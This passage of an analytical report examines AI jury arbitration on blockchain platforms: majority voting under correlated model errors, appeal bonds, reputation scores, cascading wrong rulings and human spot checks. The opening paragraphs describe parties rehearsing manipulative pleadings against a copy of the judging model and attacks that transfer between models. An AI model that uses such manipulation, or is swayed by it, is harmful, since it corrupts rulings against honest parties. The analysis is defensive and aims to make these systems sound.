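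A dishonest party can also rehearse by trying many versions of a pleading on its own copy of the model and submitting the one that works best. A human arbitrator, by contrast, may become suspicious after the first attempt. Hall's proposal to publish the exact model and prompt makes it harder for the operator to cheat, but it also gives the parties everything they need to rehearse. An operator could record the prompt's hash in advance and keep the prompt itself secret until the parties have submitted their evidence. That would limit rehearsal without letting the operator change the prompt.

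Replacing the judging model may not stop a known attack. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that attacks transferred between open models 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, and the attacks in *SafeReview* also worked on models that the attacks' developers could not inspect.

If a platform has kept the case files and the old model, it can rerun every past case with the suspicious text removed and see which rulings change. This is an advantage over an institution that discovers a corrupt arbitrator. Under ERC-8183, though, the platform could not reverse the payments.

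## Do larger AI juries and appeals correct mistakes?

If one judge misreads a case or is tricked, the others can outvote it. This is why GenLayer gives each case to five validators and roughly doubles their number when somebody appeals. Whether the extra judges help depends on how often each is right and whether they tend to be wrong about the same cases.

### The jury theorem and its conditions

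Condorcet's jury theorem applies to groups that choose by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. In its simplest form, it assumes that all judges are equally likely to be right, that each is right more often than not, and that they err independently, so one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under these assumptions, a jury becomes more accurate as it grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes such results as the technical core of the argument that democracies tend to make good decisions.

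Adding judges makes a majority vote more accurate only if each judge is right more than half the time. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94.2% of the time and a majority of 11 is right 98.8%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the figures fall to 31.7% and 24.7%.

GenLayer cites the theorem in its documentation but leaves out the first condition, stating only that a group of independent reasoners is more likely to be correct than any individual. A model can meet this condition on average but fail it in some types of case. GPT-5.2-Chat, for example, agreed with most of the human verdicts in the *CyberJurors* disputes, but with only about 48% of those in favor of sellers. If the human verdicts were correct, a majority of five independent models with this accuracy would find for those sellers about 46% of the time, and a majority of 11 about 45%.

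*Jury theorems*, a philosophical review, calls the claim that very large juries become infallible "incorrect in almost all real applications".

### Shared error

Models make a shared error when common training data, sources or methods lead them to get the same case wrong. Lindsay Lin of Dragonfly doubts that language models are independent enough for the theorem to apply, and told Forbes Croatia that people are usually more independent.

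Flawed evidence can also lead validators to make the same mistake. Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026) reproduces the instructions for Internet Court's test version of March 2026, which accepted only plain text from the parties, with no files or links. Every validator would have read the designer's description of his sketches instead of looking at them. If the description was false, the extra validators on a larger jury would have read the same false description.

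Suppose, for illustration, that in 30% of cases all the judges copy a single opinion, which is right 80% of the time, and that in the other cases they judge independently with the same accuracy. A majority vote of five judges is then right 89.9% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 is right 93.2% of the time. Adding more judges cannot raise accuracy above 94%, because in 6% of cases (20% of the 30%) they all copy the same wrong opinion.

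*SoK*, the review by Sun, Xiong and colleagues, contains a more general result, Proposition 4. Let e be each judge's error rate, n the number of judges and ρ the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and approaches 1 if they always err together. The share of wrong votes then varies as much as it would among a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

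In the example above, ρ is 0.3, so five judges are worth about 2.3 independent ones, 11 are worth 2.75, and GenLayer's stated maximum of 1,500 validators is worth 3.3. The effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many take part.

The proposition sets two limits on the majority's error rate. The first is that the majority is wrong at most v / (v + (½ − e)²) of the time, where v is e(1 − e) divided by the effective number. With e at 20% and ρ at 0.3, five judges err in at most 44% of cases and 11 in at most 39%. This limit is very cautious, since the example's five judges err in about 10%. The second is that some juries with these values err at least ρe of the time, or 6%, however large they are. Sun and colleagues prove this with the same copying arrangement as in the example. A platform that knows only e and ρ therefore cannot promise an error rate below 6% just by adding judges.

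A large jury can approach 100% accuracy even when its judges' errors are correlated. Suppose the judges never err in half the cases and each err independently 40% of the time in the other half. Their overall error rate is 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, but the jury's accuracy still approaches 100% as it grows because most judges are right even in the hard cases. Larger juries don't correct mistakes in cases that most judges get wrong, and neither the error rate nor the correlation shows how many of those there are.

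### What happened when models voted

Sun and colleagues also tested committees on their 120 AI-written answers, 72 of which people had rated as not good enough to pay for. They used eight small models, which individually approved between 19 and 67 of the poor answers. The median committee approved 44 or 45, whether it had three, five or seven members. Committees of seven all approved between 42 and 50, so larger committees were more predictable but no more accurate. Five of the eight models approved more than half of the poor answers, so they did not meet the theorem's first condition on these answers.

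The researchers also paired Qwen3.5 9B with another small model, Gemma 4 E4B, and required both to approve. Qwen alone had approved 19 poor answers, and the pair approved 17 of them. Gemma voted against none of the 19, and the other two were rejected only because it gave no usable vote. This looks like shared error, but Sun and colleagues caution that a committee's results also depend on how readily each model approves work. A very lenient second model would catch few mistakes even if its errors were independent.

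The voting rule made a large difference when a third model, Ministral 3 3B, was added. Requiring all three models to approve an answer reduced the number of approved poor answers from 17 to 13, but left more good answers unpaid. Majority voting increased the number of approved poor answers to 34, far more than Qwen had approved by itself.

A developer in the forum thread on ERC-8183, a draft standard by Crapis and colleagues, described a test in which Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek judged a delivery. Two approved it and one found the evidence insufficient. The score of 0.667 was below the required 0.700, so the evaluator rejected the job. If the score is the share of approvals, a threshold of 0.7 requires all three models to approve. Three independent models that are each right 80% of the time would then approve only 51% of good work, compared with 90% under majority voting. They would also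 approve less than 1% of bad work, compared with 10%. The developer called the thresholds "pragmatic starting points, not empirically calibrated".

### Three examiners and 26 models

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models grade Thai bar exam essays. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 models gave the same 15 essays marks out of ten. All the graders had the question, the official answer and the grading regulation.

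On 12 of the essays, the examiners agreed with one another about as well as three leading models did. The other three essays reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that is decisive in the official answer. The regulation does not specify how to grade this omission, so an examiner can call the reasoning "unusable", which allows a score of at most one, or "good", which earns seven or eight.

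| Grader | First essay | Second essay | Third essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Of the 26 models, 22 gave these essays an average of at least five, and three averaged between four and five. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A's strict reading, and only on two of the three essays.

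Suppose these models formed an escrow jury, and an average of five or more counted as a vote to pay. If the network drew five of the 26 at random, the seller would win in about 98.6% of draws. With 11 jurors, the seller would always win, because only four models would vote against payment. A buyer who shared examiner A's view would have no chance on appeal, and the jury's nearly unanimous vote would not show that one of three qualified examiners agreed with the buyer.

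The 22 models came from many developers and included large and small models, so choosing models from different companies would not have helped. Legal ability did not explain the pattern either. Eight of the models had also taken the exam, and the examiners who graded their essays did not know that any came from a model. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20 out of 30 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8, yet as graders they gave the disputed essays similar averages of 6.0 and 6.5.

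This does not prove that examiner A was right, because the regulation allows either reading and the other two examiners disagreed with A. A larger panel might show that A is unusually strict or that many examiners share A's view, but three essays answering one question are too few to tell. Most of the leading models' scores fell between the two readings, so the models did not simply copy the majority. But Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that a developer who chooses the judge that agrees most with a human panel will tend to select against the minority's reading. Agents can avoid some of these disputes by filling the gap in the rules, for instance by agreeing whether a missing font licence means no payment or a small deduction.

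### When an appeal is worth the bond

A party that loses before a small jury will appeal only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. For an amount in dispute V, a bond B and a chance of winning p, an appeal is profitable on average when pV > (1 − p)B, or p > B / (B + V). Ignoring fees, a challenger who risks a 20-token bond over a 10-token dispute therefore needs more than a two-in-three chance of winning.

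When a ruling is appealed on GenLayer, new validators review it first. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, a new leader decides the case again only if these validators agree that it needs another look, and the original and new validators then review the result together. A successful challenger gets a reward, so an appeal can be worthwhile even with a lower chance of success.

Suppose an appeal adds six validators to the original five, whose votes stand. If each validator is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a party that the first jury wrongly ruled against wins its appeal 87% of the time. A party that deserved to lose wins its appeal only 0.4% of the time, so a bond would deter bad appeals without discouraging good ones.

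If the judges copy a single opinion in 30% of cases, as before, the wronged party's chance of winning an appeal falls to 35%, because about 60% of the first jury's mistakes are shared ones that the new validators repeat. Even a challenger certain of being in the right would lose money on average by risking a 20-token bond to win back ten tokens. The bond would have to be below about 5.4 tokens for the challenger to gain on average.

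Bonds can also increase with the size of the jury. Aragon's *Appeals* describes an older blockchain court with human jurors, where appealing required a deposit of three times the total juror fees for the new round. The table assumes that each juror's fee is $1, the dispute is over $50, and the challenger loses the whole deposit if the appeal fails.

| Appeal | Jurors | Deposit | Chance of success needed |
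|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | $27 | 35% |
| Second | 27 | $81 | 62% |
| Third | 81 | $243 | 83% |

The third appeal would put nearly five times the price of the logo at risk. Such deposits discourage a losing party from appealing until a jury happens to agree with it, but they also make the largest juries of little use in small disputes.

### Who does not appeal

A low appeal rate is weak evidence that the rulings are correct, because some wronged parties never appeal. They don't notice the mistake in time, or their money is tied up in other jobs. The designer may handle thousands of orders and can treat lost bonds as a business expense, while a shop owner who buys one logo may not want to risk losing one. The designer would then get more wrong rulings reversed than his customers would, even if juries treated both sides equally.

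Outsiders could fill part of this gap. On GenLayer, anybody can challenge a ruling, and a third party can pay an appeal's transaction costs. Specialists might look for bad rulings and challenge them for the reward. But they would presumably pick rulings that a larger jury is likely to reverse, so they would have little reason to challenge errors that the larger jury would probably make too. They would also have to find the cases, understand the evidence and act within 30 minutes.

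### New evidence or another vote

GenLayer says that new validators review the existing case on appeal, but it does not mention new evidence. The Internet Court instructions that Heurist reproduces are stricter. Each party could submit evidence only once, the contract rejected late submissions, and the list of available actions did not include an appeal. If the shop owner found the other portfolio's publication date an hour after the evidence deadline, she could not give it to the jury.

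A contract that reads web pages might fetch new material in a later round, but a dishonest party could have supplied it. For example, a designer who lost the first round could publish a backdated page of sketches before the next one.

Other systems give reviewers new material. Cantina's *Escalation Procedures* covers competitions in which security researchers submit flaws. A researcher who appeals must add context or justification, and an invalid appeal costs $100. ERC-8183 has no appeals, but another developer in Crapis and colleagues' forum thread has built a system for it called AgentBond. Three reviewers compare the input, the agent's script and its output, and two of them can decide the case. The script might show that the agent downloaded the logo instead of drawing it, which reviewers couldn't establish from the finished file alone, however many of them voted.

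In the marketplace appeals studied by Du and colleagues, a new check often changed the decision, which also suggests that new evidence matters more than new judges. But requiring new evidence for every appeal would shut out a party whose jury misread complete evidence. An appeals system probably needs to allow appeals both for new evidence and for misread evidence. When the evidence was misread, a person or a very different kind of model would be more useful than six similar models.

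### The best reply for larger juries

Defenders of AI juries can accept all this and argue for mixing the models properly and giving them better evidence. The formula in Proposition 4 supports this argument. At a correlation of 0.3, 1,500 judges count as only 3.3 independent ones. If different models and sources reduced the correlation to 0.1, five judges would count as 3.6. A small, varied jury could therefore be worth more than a huge uniform one and cost far less.

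The Thai study also gives this reply some support, because three of the small models failed in different ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5, GPT-5.4 Mini rewarded correct conclusions however poor the reasoning, and GPT-5.4 Nano penalized missing citations heavily. Voting could cancel out some of these faults, but unusual mistakes alone are not a good reason to add weak models to a jury.

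Mixing models should also make attacks harder. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* claims that an attack's chance of success "drops dramatically" when it must work on several different models, but GenLayer does not appear to have published measurements of this. In the tests described earlier, attacks transferred between open models 50.5% to 62.6% of the time. If an attack always worked on one of five jurors and transferred to each of the others independently at those rates, it would win a majority in 69% to 85% of cases. That is below 100%, but not a dramatic drop. The real figure could be higher or lower because transfers between models may not be independent.

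GenLayer would also have to ensure that its juries use a mix of models. Forbes Croatia describes five validators with five different models, but according to CoinDesk, each validator chooses its own model. If 60% of validators chose the same cheap model, validators using it would form a majority on about 68% of five-member juries and 75% of 11-member ones. Appeals to larger juries would therefore make it more likely that a single model determined the outcome. Limiting each model to one or two seats on a five-member jury would prevent this, but there would not be enough different models to apply the same limit to a jury of hundreds.

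To measure how often its jurors' models make the same mistakes, GenLayer could give its juries cases with known answers, such as deliveries with a planted fault, and publish every validator's vote. If it then sent each of these cases to a jury of 11, including those nobody would have appealed, it could count how many wrong rulings the six extra validators corrected and how many right ones they overturned.

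## What happens to wrong rulings when no human reviews them?

If nobody appeals a wrong ruling, it never reaches a larger jury. Usually one party loses some money and the matter ends there. If a platform makes 10,000 rulings on $50 jobs and 500 are wrong, those 500 send $25,000 to the wrong parties. Twice as many rulings would only double the loss, because one error doesn't make the next more likely.

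An error cascades if it causes further errors or losses. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes one way this can happen among language-model agents that work together, though it doesn't deal with arbitration. A false claim enters material that other agents reuse, they rely on it, and eventually the whole group may accept it. A wrong ruling might spread similarly through a reputation score, a chain of subcontracts or a store of past decisions.

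If a model misreads the same clause in 3,000 cases, the errors share a cause, but they are not a cascade because none of them causes another. Consumer Finance Monitor expects such repeated errors to lead to class actions, and Bridget McCormack of the AAA and the law professor David Hoffman discussed them on its podcast. Repeated errors are easier to trace than cascading ones, because finding one may reveal the rest.

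### Payments that nobody can reverse

If an ERC-8183 evaluator wrongly approves the stolen logo, the designer can transfer the payment to another wallet within seconds. Because the payment is irreversible, the shop loses as much money if the platform discovers the error a week later as it would if the platform never discovered it, though the irreversibility doesn't make later rulings worse.

A wrong ruling can still lead to further losses if the losing agent needed the money. Suppose a designer's agent has 60 tokens, pays an illustrator 50 to help with a logo, and expects 100 from the shop that ordered it. If the evaluator wrongly rejects the logo, the agent has ten tokens left and cannot hire the illustrator for its next order. It misses that deadline and loses a second dispute. The second ruling would be correct, even though the first error led to it.

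### How one wrong rejection damages a reputation

Crapis and colleagues recommend that platforms record the outcome of each ERC-8183 job in the ERC-8004 agent registry. A completed job should count in the provider's favour, while a rejection should count against the provider or be neutral, depending on the reason and who rejected the work. Later contracts may then refuse providers whose score is too low.

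Suppose an honest designer has nine ratings of 95 and the evaluator's contract adds a zero for a wrongly rejected logo. The average falls from 95 to 85.5. If the next shop accepts only providers with an average of at least 90, the designer loses that job too. Nine more ratings of 95 would bring the average back to 90, but the designer would have to earn them from clients that accept lower averages.

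Losing the next job is another loss for the designer, but it isn't itself a wrong ruling. It could lead to one if a later arbiter saw the low score and became less willing to believe the designer, though this is conjecture.

The registry's scores are also currently unreliable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined about 155,000 feedback records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of the records had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. A buyer therefore usually cannot tell whether a low rating came from a ruling, a customer or a stranger. Platforms also use different scales, so if one records a successful job as 1 and another scores jobs from 0 to 100, a correct ruling in the designer's favour could lower the average.

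A dishonest agent can repair its score much faster than an honest one. The designer in the example could get back above 90 with five fake ratings of 100. These would cost less than two cents in total at the median price on the blockchain Base, $0.0027 per rating. The researchers flagged 59.2% to 90.6% of reviewers on the three blockchains as probably coordinated, because their wallets were first funded from a common source. Without those reviewers' feedback, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no score.

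The study did not examine whether false scores cost anyone money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study that found many registrations in ERC-8004 but little activity behind them. So wrong rejections have probably done little harm through the registry so far, but that could change if more buyers start to rely on it.

### Agents that abandon a damaged identity

An agent with a bad record can start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can work honestly or steal the money clients entrust to it. After stealing, it either carries on with a lower score or restarts with almost no record. A good reputation gives the agent more future income to lose, but it also attracts more money to steal.

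Let θ be the share of the entrusted money that the agent can steal, f its honest fee as a share of that money, and β the value it places on the next period's income relative to today's. If scores change very slowly, a thief has to start over and there is no deposit, the temptation to steal grows with reputation when θ(1 − β) > f. In the paper's numerical example, θ is 0.7 and f is 0.06, so an agent becomes more tempted as its reputation improves if it values the next period's income at less than about 91% of today's, and less tempted if it values it at more than that.

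Gatta and colleagues also find that stealing is generally less attractive if the thief must restart without its record than if it keeps part of it. But their model covers only deliberate misconduct. If the ruling was wrong, a forced restart would destroy a record the agent had earned honestly, so the stronger deterrent would also do more harm to innocent agents.

A newcomer with one wrong rejection has little to lose by starting over with a blank record, whereas an established designer would give up a long history. If many newcomers did this, buyers would have more reason to distrust agents without a record, and honest beginners would find it harder to get their first job.

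### Five linked rulings

Agents can also subcontract. Suppose the shop hires a branding agent, which hires a designer, which hires an illustrator, which hires a tracing service, which buys a font. The logo turns out to be a copy, and all five contracts end in disputes. If each ruling is independently right 90% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

One wrong ruling can leave the loss with an innocent party. If the illustrator copied the drawing, the illustrator should refund the designer, who should refund the branding agent, who should refund the shop. If the arbiter wrongly finds for the illustrator, the designer must refund the branding agent and still pay for the copied drawing.

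These errors add up without causing further errors, to an average of 0.5 wrong rulings per chain. The average rises to 0.72 if each arbiter reads the previous ruling and a wrong one lowers the arbiter's accuracy from 90% to 50%. The chance that all five rulings are right is still 59%, because those chains contain no error to spread. To find out whether its errors spread, a platform would have to compare how often rulings are wrong after a wrong ruling and after a right one.

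A single arbiter could instead decide the whole chain at once. If one finding about who copied the drawing settled all five disputes and was right 90% of the time, all five rulings would be right in 90% of chains. The average would still be half a wrong ruling per chain, because all five rulings would be wrong in the other 10%. All five contracts would also have to name the same arbiter before any work began.

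### When a later ruling corrects an earlier one

A later arbiter may also notice a mistake and stop it from spreading. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models write rulings in 120 US Supreme Court cases. The researchers planted a false procedural fact, such as the wrong lower-court result, in one lawyer's argument but left the correct record in the file. The models repeated the false fact in only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%).

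The result suggests that a later arbiter will rarely repeat a factual error if it has the original evidence. However, the models may have remembered the cases instead of checking the record, and the error came from a lawyer, not an earlier ruling. Even if a later arbiter avoids the error, it may not report it. Without special instructions, the models pointed out the false fact in only 9% of rulings.

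Results were worse on questions of judgement. In a test based on academic peer review, one AI chair recommended whether to accept a paper, and a second made the final decision using the same paper and reviews. When three vague reviews argued against the conference's real decision, the final decision followed them 48% of the time. The second chair agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases, so the second reading changed almost nothing. This doesn't show that the second chair deferred to the first, since it might have reached the same conclusions alone.

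Findings can also lose their qualifications as they pass from one ruling to the next. When models summarised evidence for a parliamentary committee, 39% of the claims they cited had lost both of the witness's limitations. Human readers of a sample put the loss between 14% and 85%, so the exact figure is doubtful. In a chain of disputes, "one blurred image suggests copying" could similarly become "the illustrator copied the drawing" by the next ruling. An arbiter in a linked dispute should therefore receive the original files as well as the earlier decision.

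### Past rulings as precedents and training data

A platform that wants consistent rulings may show its model similar past cases. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how the decisions recorded for those cases affect the decision in a new one. In one example, a customer asked for a refund on a game after an update removed its advertised online mode. The customer had played for three hours, one hour more than the limit for a guaranteed refund.

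Researchers gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash this refund request alongside three near-copies of it. The model approved the refund in none of six attempts when the copies were marked "deny", and in all six when the researchers changed only those decisions to "approve".

Across 65 close cases based on public policies, the same change raised approvals by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. One wrong ruling could therefore lead to another wrong ruling in a nearly identical close case. The effect on DeepSeek fell to nine points when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy.

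Correct precedents also affected the decisions. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of requests when given no past cases, 44.1% when given correctly approved cases, and 28.7% when given correctly denied ones. Approved cases may have lowered the rate because a borderline request looks weak beside cases that clearly deserve approval.

Yao and colleagues did not add the new decisions to the store of past cases, so they could not see whether an error would keep spreading. A rough calculation suggests that it might fade. When DeepSeek was shown past cases whose facts supported denial, it approved 73.6% of requests if the recorded decisions were "approve" and 28.7% if they were "deny". If each ruling became the only precedent for the next and had this same effect, one wrong decision would shift the chance of approval by about 45 percentage points in the next ruling, 20 in the second and nine in the third.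 But if the store kept the original case and showed it in every similar dispute, its influence would not fade.

In another test, a quarter of the recorded decisions in the store were wrong. New decisions shifted 18.3 points towards the wrong ones when the errors were random, and 40.2 points when the errors were in the cases that the search ranked highest. Having a model decide each past case again before it was used reduced both shifts to less than ten points. However, the checking models also made mistakes, and the reduction fell short of the 70% goal on the measure chosen in advance.

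Training a new model on past rulings could spread errors further, because the errors might affect every case and not only those with a similar precedent. This is conjecture, since Yao and colleagues put past cases in the prompt rather than training a model on them. The AAA trained its AI Arbitrator on its own construction awards, which people presumably wrote. The risk would be greater if a later version learned from awards the tool had drafted.

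None of these studies documents a cascade of wrong AI rulings from one real dispute to the next. Yao and colleagues used written test cases, Xie and colleagues planted their errors, and the research on ERC-8004 did not examine the consequences of false scores. The experiments do make some links in such a cascade plausible.

### Choosing rulings for a person to check

Suppose a platform makes 10,000 rulings, 500 of them wrong, and can pay a person to check 200 of them. This person recognises every error in the rulings they check. The 200 largest disputes are worth $1,000 each and the others $20 each, and errors are equally common in both groups. The AI models split their votes on 1,000 rulings, 200 of them wrong. Four hundred losing parties complain, 120 of them with good reason. These numbers are invented for illustration.

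| Which 200 rulings the person checks | Wrong rulings found, on average | Money at stake in those wrong rulings |
|---|---|---|
| A random 2% | 10 | About $400 |
| The largest disputes | 10 | $10,000 |
| A sample of split votes | 40 | About $1,600 |
| A sample of complaints | 60 | About $2,400 |

Every alternative to random checks misses some kinds of wrong rulings, although random checks look like the worst choice here. Checking the largest disputes will miss somebody who attacks thousands of small jobs. Complaints, like appeals, miss errors that the losing party doesn't notice or pursue. Checking split votes misses all 300 errors on which the models agreed, even if the person reads all 1,000 split rulings.

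Such unanimous errors may be common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* took 84 of the most confident mistakes made by the judging system Jev and collected three verdicts on each from language models. The language models repeated Jev's mistake in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been unrelated. The sample was chosen for Jev's high confidence, so the 96% doesn't apply to all errors. But neither a split vote nor a low confidence score would have flagged most of these mistakes.

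Only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. In the example, 20% of the split rulings are wrong, but that figure can't be used to estimate the error rate among unanimous rulings. If a random check of 200 rulings finds ten errors, the platform can estimate its error rate at 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. Checking 800 rulings and finding 40 errors would narrow the interval to about 4% to 7%.

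The estimate also depends on reviewers not simply accepting the AI's answer. If they missed a third of the errors, the platform would estimate its error rate at about 3.3% instead of 5%.

At $300 an hour and ten minutes per case, 200 checks would cost $10,000, or $1 for each of the 10,000 rulings. That is affordable for disputes over $50 logos but is nearly four times the average x402 payment. A sensible compromise might be to check 100 random rulings and 100 complaints. In the example, this would find 35 errors on average and still give a rough estimate of the error rate. If one error came from a misread clause, the platform could search for other cases with that clause.

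### Limiting the loss

Finding a wrong ruling helps the losing party only if somebody can still undo its effects. A platform can make that possible by delaying payment until the time for a review has passed. Under ERC-8183, the evaluator would have to hold back its decision, and the job's deadline would have to fall after the review. But delays also tie up honest sellers' money. A designer who finishes ten $50 logos a day would have $3,500 tied up under a seven-day delay, so a platform might delay only large payments and those that somebody has challenged.

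Platforms can also make reputation entries reversible. ERC-8004 allows whoever left a rating to revoke it, which removes it from the registry's average but leaves it visible and marked as revoked. If the evaluator's contract recorded a wrong rejection, that contract would need a function for revoking it. Otherwise the designer could only reply to it. A platform could avoid the problem by recording nothing until the review period ends.

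*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends replacing the plain average with a median or an average that leaves out extreme values. With nine ratings of 95 and one of zero, the designer's median would still be 95. But a median would also ignore a single deserved rejection.

A loss cap limits the damage from a wrong ruling even if nobody notices it. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buyer who bases payments directly on a reputation score may risk an arbitrarily large sum, because the score sets no limit. A platform could, for example, let its AI arbiter release at most $5,000 before a person checks a sample of the rulings. A seller who had learned to fool the arbiter could then steal at most that much before the check.

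Caps on individual agents are easier to evade than caps on groups. Under Abba Baba's $10 limit for newcomers, someone with 100 new identities could put $1,000 at risk. *AgentValve* limits the total that honest agents extend to a group of connected identities, so adding fake ones does not raise it. Any cap will hold up some honest trade, and a platform that sets it very low will need a person to check rulings almost continuously.
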